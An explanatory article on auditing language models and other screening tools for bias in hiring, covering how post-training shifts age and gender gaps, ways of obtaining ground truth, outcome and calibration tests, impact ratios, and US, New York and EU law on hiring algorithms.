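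Much of the average change for gender also comes from one model, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose gap in favor of women rose from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without that model, the average change is 0.5 points, which is still statistically significant.

The results for age are more consistent. The penalty for older applicants grew after post-training in eight of the ten models, with the largest increase in Granite 4, from zero to 10 points. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time, post-training again lowered the scores of older applicants relative to younger ones, but by only 0.075 points on a ten-point scale.

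Olmo 3's developer publishes versions from several stages of post-training, so the age penalty can be compared across them. The penalty was 5.1 points in the base model and 10.1 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. The two later stages, which train the model on preferences between answers and on tasks with checkable solutions, reduced it only slightly, to 9.3. This suggests that the example answers were the source of the increase, but the evidence comes from a single model.

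Post-training may also have amplified a preference that was already there. Base models often choose almost at random because they haven't learned to follow instructions, and a model whose choices barely depend on the applicants can't show much bias. After post-training, the models relied more on how well applicants matched the vacancy. In Olmo 3, the effect of matching skills grew by a factor of 1.8 from the base model to the finished one, and so did the age penalty. But amplification can't explain all the changes, because Qwen 3.5 and Falcon H1 also became more responsive to skills while their age penalties shrank, and Olmo 3's small preference for Black names disappeared.

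It is also unclear whether the age penalty reflects an accurate judgment. Each profile listed a current job title, a degree and some skills, but no work history, so an applicant who graduated in 1996 could have the same title as one who graduated in 2020. A model might infer that the older applicant's career had stalled. Neumark warns of this problem in experiments on human employers, who may think less of an older applicant whose résumé shows no more experience than a younger one's. The penalty could reflect that inference, a false belief about older workers or a preference for younger ones. Finding the stage of training that produced the penalty doesn't show which of these explains it.

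These results also don't explain the reversal that Gao and colleagues found. All ten models date from 2025 or later, and the largest has 35 billion parameters. OpenAI has never released the base version of GPT-3.5-turbo, so outsiders can't test whether its preference for white names came from the training text. They could instead test Llama-3.1-8B, which was at the other end of the range in Gao and colleagues' audit, with the largest preference for Black names (3.01 points). Meta has published its base version. Bone and colleagues' software forces a model to pick one of the permitted answers, so it can audit a base model whose output would otherwise ramble. Running the 24,024 pairs through both versions would show how much of that preference post-training added.

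## How to obtain a ground truth to compare against

An observed gap between groups combines the gap an accurate model would show with the difference in the model's errors for each group. Anyone who defines bias as deviation from the ground truth therefore has to find out how applicants would actually perform. In a simulated task, the designer sets each applicant's odds of success. Outside a simulation, an auditor has to use employers' records, ask experts, or write résumés that deliberately make one candidate better.

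### Employers' records

Past hiring decisions are the easiest records to find, but comparing a model against them only tests whether it picks the people employers used to pick. Amazon's screening algorithm marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "captain of women's crew team". An auditor who treated the company's earlier choices as ground truth might have counted that penalty as accurate.

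An employer's past decisions can be a poor guide even to its own later choices. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied how a Fortune 500 company chose whom to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Among the applicants interviewed, those with the kind of profile recruiters usually picked were no more likely to be hired than the others.

Li and colleagues also compared two algorithms for choosing interviewees. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other gave extra credit to applicants whose chances were uncertain, to learn about them. By their estimates, the company would have hired 32% of the first algorithm's picks and 27% of the second's, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks. But the first algorithm would have cut the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants from 9.4%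 to 4.2%, while the second would have raised it to 24.3%. Since both algorithms had much higher estimated hiring rates than the recruiters, beating the recruiters on that measure doesn't show that a model has found the right share for each group.

Job performance is closer to what someone who objects to equal odds has in mind. Employers usually measure it through managers' ratings, which can also be biased. Li and colleagues cite a study by Benson and others in which managers underestimated women's potential. Ratings also exist only for people who got the job, so the employer's decision determines whose outcomes can be seen. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

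Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply with equally good résumés. In each group, 20 people make a strong impression at interview and have a 90% chance of succeeding in the job. Another 40 make a fair impression and have a 60% chance, and the remaining 40 make a poor impression and have a 30% chance. The base rate of success is therefore 54% in both groups. The employer doesn't record these impressions. It is biased, and hires everyone from group A who makes at least a fair impression, but only those from group B who make a strong one.

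| What the auditor treats as the truth | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Success of all applicants (unknown in practice) | 54% | 54% |
| Success of the people hired | 70% | 90% |
| Success of all applicants, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 42% | 18% |
| The employer's decision to hire | 60% | 20% |

An auditor who relied on the performance of the people hired would conclude that B applicants are 20 points more likely to succeed than A applicants. A model that gave all 200 applicants the same score would seem biased against B, and a model that favoured B by 20 points would seem accurate. Counting rejected applicants as failures, or using the hiring decision itself as the measure of success, produces an error in the opposite direction.

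Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this reversal under certain conditions. If an employer holds one group to a higher standard and bases its decisions partly on information missing from the data, an algorithm trained on the performance of its hires will favour that group, and the more biased the employer was, the more it will do so. They assume that the employer measures performance without bias. If managers also underrate the Bs they hire, the two distortions will partly cancel, and it won't be possible to tell from the ratings by how much.

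Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes, but each method needs an assumption. Li and colleagues weighted the applicants whose outcomes they knew. If a company interviewed one in five applicants with a certain kind of résumé, each of those interviewees counts five times. This works if the interviewees resemble the other applicants with similar résumés, which is plausible when recruiters see little besides the résumé. Li and colleagues could check this because the company they studied assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. If recruiters could spot strengths that the data didn't record, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better than those chosen by lenient ones, but they didn't.

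Weighting would not fix the problem in the invented example. The data don't include the interview impressions, and even if they did, the employer hired no Bs who made a fair impression, so nobody hired could represent that group. The only sure remedy is to select some applicants at random, which is expensive when filling jobs but fairly cheap when granting first interviews.

The problem gets worse if a model keeps retraining on the people it selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which everyone the model accepts turns out well. The data then contain nothing that contradicts the model's rule, so retraining makes the rule as extreme as the settings allow.

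### Expert opinion

Recruiters can rate every applicant, including those no employer would have hired, so expert ratings avoid the selective-labels problem. But these ratings are opinions about performance, often formed quickly. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At the company Li and colleagues studied, an applicant's chance of an interview depended partly on which recruiter reviewed the application. They also cite a survey of research in many fields, which found that experts almost never predict better than a mechanical rule.

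Averaging the ratings of several recruiters would cancel out their individual quirks, but not a prejudice they share. If they all give lower ratings to applicants with Black names, a model that does the same will be scored as correct. For this reason, Castleman and colleagues reject both human ratings and past hires as ground truth.

### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test, called an outcome test, that needs outcomes only for the people selected. If an employer demands more of group B than of group A, the people it hires from group B should be better on average and succeed more often. The test compares success rates among the people hired and treats a higher rate in one group as a sign that the employer held that group to a higher standard.

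The average hire's chance of success is weak evidence of the minimum chance the employer required. In the next example, three groups of 100 people apply, and the employer knows each person's chance of success.

| Group | 90% chance | 70% chance | 50% chance | 30% chance | Minimum chance to be hired | Number hired | Success among hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 80 | 75% |
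| B | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 70 | 67% |
| C | 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 40 | 75% |

If groups A and B face the same bar but more people in A are far above it, A's hires will succeed more often, and an outcome test would wrongly indicate that the employer discriminates against A. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The test should compare marginal hires, those who only just got in, but the average success rate also includes everyone who cleared the bar easily.

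The opposite mistake, missing real bias, is just as easy to make. The As and Cs whom the employer hires succeed equally often, so the test detects no bias. Yet the employer turns away 30 Cs who each have a 50% chance of success while hiring 20 As with the same chance.

Adding the selection rates helps, but not always. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes two hypothetical police forces that are harsher on different groups, which cannot be detected by comparing their search rates and success rates. Both search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. One force searches red drivers who are at least 30% likely to be carrying contraband and blue drivers who are at least 35% likely, so it is harsher on red drivers. The other uses thresholds of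 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so it is harsher on blue drivers.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, worked out when hiring rates and success rates together can be trusted. One group's share of applicants must steadily rise or steadily fall as applicants' chance of success increases. Under that condition, if an employer hires a smaller share of that group and the group's hires succeed more often, then the employer held the group to a higher bar.

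In the table, the employer hires fewer Bs than As, but the Bs succeed less often, so the signs conflict and the combined test correctly does not flag discrimination against B. But the test misses the discrimination against C, because the Cs succeed only as often as the As. A success rate of 76% among the Cs would have been enough to detect it.

The condition can fail when an employer can judge one group's chances more precisely than another's. In a lending example by Gaebler and Goel, a bank lends to everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of the other, of whom 67% repay, so the combined test indicates discrimination where there is none. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition roughly held in all the data they checked, which covered loans, law students, criminal defendants and police stops, but not hiring.

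A language model's scores and cut-off are on record, unlike a human recruiter's, so an auditor can compare how often people just above the cut-off succeed in each group. In the table, they would succeed 50% of the time in groups A and B but 70% of the time in group C. This comparison requires many hires near the cut-off. It also assumes that the recruiters who make the final decision don't hold one group to a higher standard, since that would change who gets hired and can be compared.

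### Calibration and error rates

Comparing people with the same score is a way to test calibration. A score is calibrated if 30% of the applicants given a 30% chance of success do succeed, and likewise for every other score. It is equally calibrated for two groups if this is true within each group. This is close to the objector's demand that a model's estimates match the ground truth.

Such a model may still make more mistakes about one group. In the earlier pool of 200 applicants, for example, the certificate rule's estimates (80% with the certificate, 30% without) are right in both groups. The rule advances the 60 As and 40 Bs who hold the certificate.

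| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would succeed | 60 | 50 |
| Of these, wrongly rejected | 12 (20%) | 18 (36%) |
| Applicants who would fail | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, wrongly advanced | 12 (30%) | 8 (16%) |

Every estimate is correct, but a good B applicant is almost twice as likely to be rejected as a good A applicant because fewer of the good B applicants have the certificate.

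The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an equation in 2017 that shows why this is hard to avoid. Let p be a group's base rate and V the share of advanced applicants who would succeed. Let M be the share of good applicants whom the model wrongly rejects, and F the share of bad applicants whom it wrongly advances. Then

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

For group A this gives 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for group B 1 × 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16, as in the table. If two groups have the same V and M but different base rates, F must differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that all three can match only if the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions.

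An employer can equalize one error rate across groups by using a different cut-off for each group. In an example with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lowers the second group's cut-off to 0.30, which brings the share of bad candidates accepted to 26.9% in both groups. But people with the same score can then get different decisions depending on their group.

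Sometimes a calibrated score can also give equal error rates with one particular cut-off for everybody. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that the proofs apply when a single output has to meet both conditions, whereas here the score is calibrated and the decisions based on it have equal error rates.

The certificate pool happens to allow this. Suppose the model treats nine of the 60 certified As, chosen at random, as if they had no certificate, and seven of the 60 uncertified Bs as if they had one. In each group, it then wrongly rejects about 32% of the good applicants and wrongly advances about 26% of the bad ones. To keep its scores calibrated, it gives scores of 80% to the As it advances and 39% to the other As, and 73% to the Bs it advances and 30% to the other Bs. Everyone above 50% advances. Because the model discards information, about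 75 of the 98 people it advances would succeed, compared with 80 out of 100 before, and nine As lose an interview despite holding the certificate. Reich and Vijaykumar show that more informative data makes such solutions easier to find.

An auditor who finds unequal error rates hasn't shown that the model's estimates are wrong. The auditor has to check calibration separately, which also requires outcomes for people the employer may never have hired.

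### Résumé pairs with a known answer

Castleman and colleagues work around the missing outcomes by writing résumés that deliberately make one candidate more qualified than another. They collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories, mostly technology and sales jobs, and had a language model list each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job, they wrote a basic résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They made stronger versions by adding one to three preferred qualifications and weaker versions by removing one to three required ones. They also reworded the basic résumé without changing its qualifications, to create pairs of equally qualified candidates.

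They signalled race and gender through names, or through awards and posts in professional associations. They built 6,809 pairs of candidates, of which 2,361 had a stronger candidate and 4,448 had two equal ones. They gave each pair, with the job description, to nine models, which answered "first", "second" or "abstain". The right answer was the stronger candidate if there was one and "abstain" otherwise.

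These are the results of six of the models for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Abstained when candidates were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |

An audit needs both columns to judge a model. Gemma appears excellent when one candidate is stronger, but when the two are equal it usually picks one anyway. Llama 3.3 70B seems to treat equal candidates fairly and would have earned nearly full marks in an audit that used only equal pairs, but it also abstains in many pairs where one candidate is clearly stronger.

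Small differences were the hardest to detect. Across all the jobs in the main test, GPT-5 chose the stronger candidate in 83% to 90% of pairs that differed by one qualification, depending on which model had written the résumés, and in 98% to 99% of pairs that differed by three. When models failed to choose the stronger candidate, they usually abstained, except for Llama 3.1 8B, which mostly chose the weaker one. Accuracy fell by nine points on average when the researchers started from a small number of real résumés posted on Reddit, so the scores for synthetic résumés probably overstate accuracy on real ones somewhat.

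The design can measure bias and accuracy together. If a model picks the stronger candidate less often when that candidate is Black, it makes more mistakes that disadvantage Black applicants. An auditor can show this without performance data. Castleman and colleagues report that such mistakes were about equally common for all groups, at 39% to 46%. But these rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. By their definition, a rate of 39% means that the models chose the stronger candidate only 61% of the time, while the average elsewhere in the study is above 80%. The comparison needs recalculating before anyone relies on it.

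With equal candidates, names had little effect, and the models wrongly preferred members of each group in 10% to 12% of cases. Awards and associations had a larger effect, with rates of 14% for white men and 22% to 25% for the other groups. Some of this may come from the cues themselves, because an award from a "European Men's Professional Association" is unusual on a résumé. When the models had to choose, they picked white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

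The appendix reports that white software engineers did better than Black ones when the models could abstain. This is probably a copying error, because the race figures for that job are identical to the gender figures for all nine models.

The built-in answers are sometimes debatable too. In one pair, the summary of the candidate meant to be stronger added a "technical curiosity and passion for staying current", and six of nine models abstained. A recruiter might reasonably do the same, since anyone can claim that. In another pair, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, and seven of eight models abstained. The job description asked for a degree "or equivalent practical experience", so a model that treated the candidates as equal may have read it correctly.

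For the objector, the more serious limit is that the study treats equally qualified candidates as equally good, but a ground truth was supposed to show whether an A and a B with the same résumé would perform equally well. The study also can't show who is better when each candidate has something the other lacks, as in most real choices. It can catch plain mistakes, though, and employers can run it on their own job descriptions.

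### Scoring models against employers' decisions

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used real applicants to compare nine language models with a hiring system called Match Score, and found that Match Score performed best. All four authors work for Eightfold, the hiring software company that makes Match Score.

The study used about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed from the résumés. A candidate counted as successful if the employer advanced them, for example to an on-site interview, an offer or a job. The main measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

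To measure fairness, they set each system's cut-off at its median score and calculated each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The table shows the lowest ratio for any group. In the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

| System | AUC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
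| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

The other five language models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.76 and racial impact ratios of 0.640 to 0.786. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that a purpose-built system can be more accurate and fairer than a general one.

The accuracy result is believable but means less than it seems to. The label records employers' decisions, not anyone's job performance. Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data, while the language models got only a prompt, so it had an advantage in predicting employers' choices, including any biased ones. The study also doesn't report whether recruiters saw the Match Score while deciding. If they did, some candidates may have progressed because of it.

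The fairness result doesn't show bias in the objector's sense or in the sense of a paired audit, because the models received no names and the groups consisted of different people applying for different jobs. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian, 68.5% of white and 65.9% of Black candidates, but the study doesn't show whether the groups were equally qualified. Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the differences to "inherent bias within the LLMs", although their data can't establish that.

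The cut-offs also weren't equally strict. Because many candidates had tied scores, Match Score and GPT-4o selected well over 60% of women, while Llama 4 Maverick selected 52%. Lenient cut-offs tend to push impact ratios towards 1, which is the ratio when a system selects everyone.

The researchers had employers' decisions for every candidate, which would have allowed a better test. They could have calculated what share of each group's successful candidates each system selected, and whether candidates with the same score succeeded equally often in every group, but they report neither. They also don't say how often employers advanced each group, so we can't tell whether Match Score's nearly equal selection rates were closer to the employers' decisions than the language models' unequal ones.

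## Which standard to judge a gap by

Even an auditor who knew how every applicant would perform would have to choose a standard to judge a gap by. Equal treatment requires identical decisions for identical applicants, so a paired audit should find no gap. If the standard is similar selection rates, the groups should get interviews at about the same rate, even if their résumés differ. The reader who objected to equal odds cared about accuracy instead, which can require a model to treat two identical résumés differently.

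### Judging people on their own record

The case for equal treatment starts with the individual applicant. In the earlier example, an accurate model rejected a certified B applicant because 75% of certified Bs succeed, compared with 85% of certified As. She may well be one of the 75%, but she loses her chance because of how other people have performed, and she cannot change her group.

Someone who puts accuracy first can reply that every hiring decision relies on averages. An employer who prefers graduates also judges applicants by how other people with a degree have performed, and rejects some who would have done the job well. If that average is acceptable evidence, so is an equally reliable group average, and ignoring it means hiring more people who fail. Ignoring it also underrates applicants from group A, whose certificates are stronger evidence that they can do the job than a model that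 ignores group would assume.

This reply shows that nobody is judged purely as an individual, but it doesn't make race comparable to a degree. Applicants earn their degrees, and others can try to earn one. Using race may also add little accuracy, because an informative résumé already accounts for most of the difference between groups. A work sample would account for more of it and give the employer information about the applicant herself. The employer also needs to know the true group averages, which records of past hires often distort.

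Acting on group averages can also perpetuate them. Suppose a training course costs $3,000 and getting the job is worth $10,000. The course raises an A applicant's chance of getting the job by 40 percentage points, so it is worth $4,000 on average. Because employers give less weight to B applicants' training, the course raises their chance by only 20 points and is worth $2,000, so they skip it. The employers' belief that B applicants are less well trained on average remains accurate every year, partly because employers act on it.

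This requires applicants to know how employers will judge them, which is unlikely when a language model does the screening. But people who don't get a first job also miss out on the experience that would improve their next application, whether or not they know why an employer rejected them.

The obvious way to apply equal treatment is to remove cues to a person's group. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), 20 models chose between a man and a woman in situations such as promotions, mortgage applications and university admissions. They picked the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents stated each person's gender, and 54.1% when only the names revealed it. When the person chosen would be worse off, as in layoffs and evictions, they picked the woman 48.7% of the time. Rozado recommends masking gender and ethnicity but still monitoring results by group, because indirect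 cues can remain after masking.

### Correcting for disadvantage

Supporters of deliberate correction start from the same vicious circle. If discrimination has kept a group out of good schools and jobs, judging everyone by the resulting résumés prolongs the disadvantage. A preference for that group gets some of its members into jobs where they can build a record. It may also make hiring decisions more accurate, if members of the group had to meet a higher standard to earn the same credentials. The main objection is that the preference harms individual applicants who did nothing wrong, while the benefit may go to the least disadvantaged members of the favoured group.

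Research on "difference awareness" examines when a language model should treat groups differently. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to recognize differences between groups that matter for a fair decision. For example, the US military draft has historically applied to men but not women, so a model that always treated both alike could get the facts wrong. The study tested ten models on four sets of questions from an earlier benchmark. In each set, the answer key has equal treatment as the answer to 1,000 questions and different treatment as the answer to another 1,000.

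One set of questions is about whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither group in an occupation. For college teachers, the correct answer is Black Americans, because they are severely underrepresented. For sewing machine operators, the correct answer is neither group, because representation is fairly balanced.

Let A be the number of times a model picks the right group when the key calls for different treatment, and W the number of times it picks either group when the key calls for equal treatment. The two scores are

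difference awareness = A / 1,000

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

A model that always named the disadvantaged group would score a perfect 1 on difference awareness but 0.5 on contextual awareness. A model that always answered "neither" would score 0 on difference awareness, and its contextual awareness would be undefined.

Earlier studies found that models do badly on such questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Their method makes a model decide whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment before answering. It produced the highest difference awareness of the five methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. That score alone doesn't show better judgement, because a model can raise it by naming a group more often in every situation.

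The answer key also assumes an answer to the moral question. Supporters of equal treatment and supporters of correction disagree about whether underrepresentation justifies a special effort, so a model can lose points for holding a common view. A model can also support such an effort without favouring anyone's application. For example, it could endorse a university's policy of advertising more widely among Black graduates and then judging every application by the same standard, and still pass a paired audit.

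Even someone who favours correction has reason to object to an accidental preference in a screening model. Nobody chose its size or decided when it should end, and it may not help people in the occupations where they are underrepresented. In Rozado's audit of 70 occupations, the models' preference for women was stronger in occupations where more women already worked.

### Selection rates as a warning sign

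A paired audit can't detect a requirement that is the same for everyone but excludes one group more than another. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a power company that required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

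Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is treating someone differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group.

Selection rates can reveal a possible disparate impact without any evidence of intent or job performance. The usual measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The warning level of 0.8, or four-fifths, comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A low ratio doesn't by itself make an employer liable.

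The impact ratio and the gap can give very different impressions of the same result, because

impact ratio = 1 − gap / selection rate of the favoured group.

| | Favoured group's rate | Other group's rate | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 | 0.67 |
| Employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
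| GPT-3.5-turbo in the paired audit | about 92% | about 90% | 2.12 | 0.98 |
| The same gap at a rate of 50% | 50% | 47.88% | 2.12 | 0.96 |
| The same gap at a rate of 5% | 5% | 2.88% | 2.12 | 0.58 |

A gap of 2.12 points violates the four-fifths guideline only when the favoured group's selection rate is below 10.6%. The last two rows keep the gap fixed to show the arithmetic, but if an employer became more selective, the gap would probably change too.

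The impact ratio also depends on whether it compares interviews or rejections. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced Black-named and white-named applicants at nearly the same rate. But it rejected about 10% of Black-named applicants and 8% of white-named ones, which made Black-named applicants about a quarter more likely to be rejected. An auditor should report both groups' selection rates, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

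Sample size matters too. Selecting five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from another gives an impact ratio of 0.6, but that difference could easily arise by chance. Regulators therefore also consider whether the difference is statistically significant.

### Four million applications

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) calculated impact ratios from real decisions in a study of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which had applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants who scored above a cut-off. These were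 not language models, but the same questions arise when interpreting their selection rates.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, so the vendor passes the four-fifths test. The researchers then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% had an impact ratio below 0.8 that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The same was true for Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883 positions.

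Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* mistakenly presents these percentages as shares of applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have advanced. These results cover only the roughly 40% of applicants who gave their race, so the full number could be higher.

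Pooling jobs can hide such a result. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of both groups for warehouse jobs, but 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants for finance jobs. The impact ratio in finance is 0.7. If three-quarters of the Black applicants but only half of the white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the rest apply for finance jobs, the vendor recommends 67% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants overall. Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. If a vendor recommends both groups at the same rate for each job, but a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants apply for jobs with low recommendation rates, Black applicants' overall rate will be lower.

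The results for individual positions still don't show that equally good applicants received unequal treatment. The models did not receive names or race, so two people with identical game results got the same score from the same model. An audit that changed only the applicant's race would have found no gap. In Smith's interview with the researchers, Bana suggests that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, but calls this a guess and says the study contains no causal evidence.

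Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of how well applicants would do the job. In drchiu's Hacker News thread *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, a commenter called Eridrus objects that a group could appear to suffer discrimination because more of its members apply for jobs they aren't qualified for. The data neither rule this out nor support it, because nothing in the study shows that the recommendations predicted performance. The models recommended applicants who resembled current employees, and biased hiring may have shaped that workforce. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) says the extra applications would have come from "qualified" candidates, but the study did not measure qualifications.

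The study also looked at whether the same applicants were rejected everywhere, a harm that comparing groups would miss. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, more than independent decisions would produce. A simulation suggests that applicants would have to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected by all of them to below 0.1%, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent.

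Some of these repeated rejections could be accurate, since a weak applicant may be unsuitable for many jobs. Bommasani and colleagues point out that rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment were close to independent. But the experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be similarly appealing, so it included few weak applicants whom every employer would reject. The comparison therefore can't show that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections.

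### What US law tests

US law uses both equal treatment and selection rates. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against an individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and even an accurate generalization about a group does not usually justify doing so. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the utility had required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. Although this was true, the Supreme Court ruled against the utility because the law protects individuals, and many women do not outlive the average man.

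The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel says in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that religion, sex or national origin can occasionally be a genuine requirement for a job, but race never can. The office also says that business necessity is no defence against a claim of intentional discrimination.

White and male applicants have the same protection. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected an extra burden that some courts had placed on plaintiffs from majority groups. The preference for Black names in several recent models therefore raises the same legal question as GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for white names. A paired audit can show that a name changed the decision, but a disparate-treatment case also depends on intent. It is unclear how courts will apply that requirement to an employer that didn't know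 how its model treated names.

The law has given employers limited room to correct for past disadvantage. ASE, an employers' association, summarizes two Supreme Court decisions that allowed voluntary affirmative action where a traditionally segregated job category had a manifest imbalance. The measures had to be temporary and narrowly tailored, and could not unnecessarily harm other employees. A model's accidental preference is not designed to meet those conditions. The Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings may have undermined both decisions.

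A disparate-impact case has three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. Accuracy matters mainly in the employer's defence, because a tool that predicts job performance is easier to justify.

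On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers towards racial quotas. One of its examples is New Haven's fire department, which lost in the Supreme Court after throwing out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.

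The opinion presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related. An employer would have to show only that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The guidelines call for detailed studies of whether a test with an adverse impact predicts performance or measures something important to the job. If courts adopted the opinion's approach, an employer might not need such a study to defend a language model's scores.

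The opinion doesn't change the statute. Private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains. But federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, removed references to the guidelines from its personnel rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Anyone who relies on the four-fifths guideline should check whether the rescission has taken effect. The impact ratio would still be a useful statistic without the guideline.

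### New York, the Workday case and Europe

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits that report impact ratios by race and sex. Employers must publish the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Bommasani and colleagues criticize the city's guidance because it appears to let a vendor merge data from many employers and positions, which could hide the kind of disparity they found. They also cite research showing that employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law.

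The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* relies mainly on disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of those employers. In 2025, the judge allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The disability claim about gaps in employment history also survived, in 2026. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

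The Office of Legal Counsel says its opinion doesn't address disparate impact under the age-discrimination law, so its argument doesn't affect the collective claim. To prove that claim, the plaintiffs will need evidence that the software screens out older applicants disproportionately. A name-swapping audit wouldn't provide it, because changing an applicant's name doesn't change a long career or an old graduation date.

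The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk but sets no maximum gap or minimum impact ratio. Providers will have to manage risks and examine their training data for possible bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main duties for hiring systems to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Bommasani and colleagues give the earlier start date, August 2, 2026.
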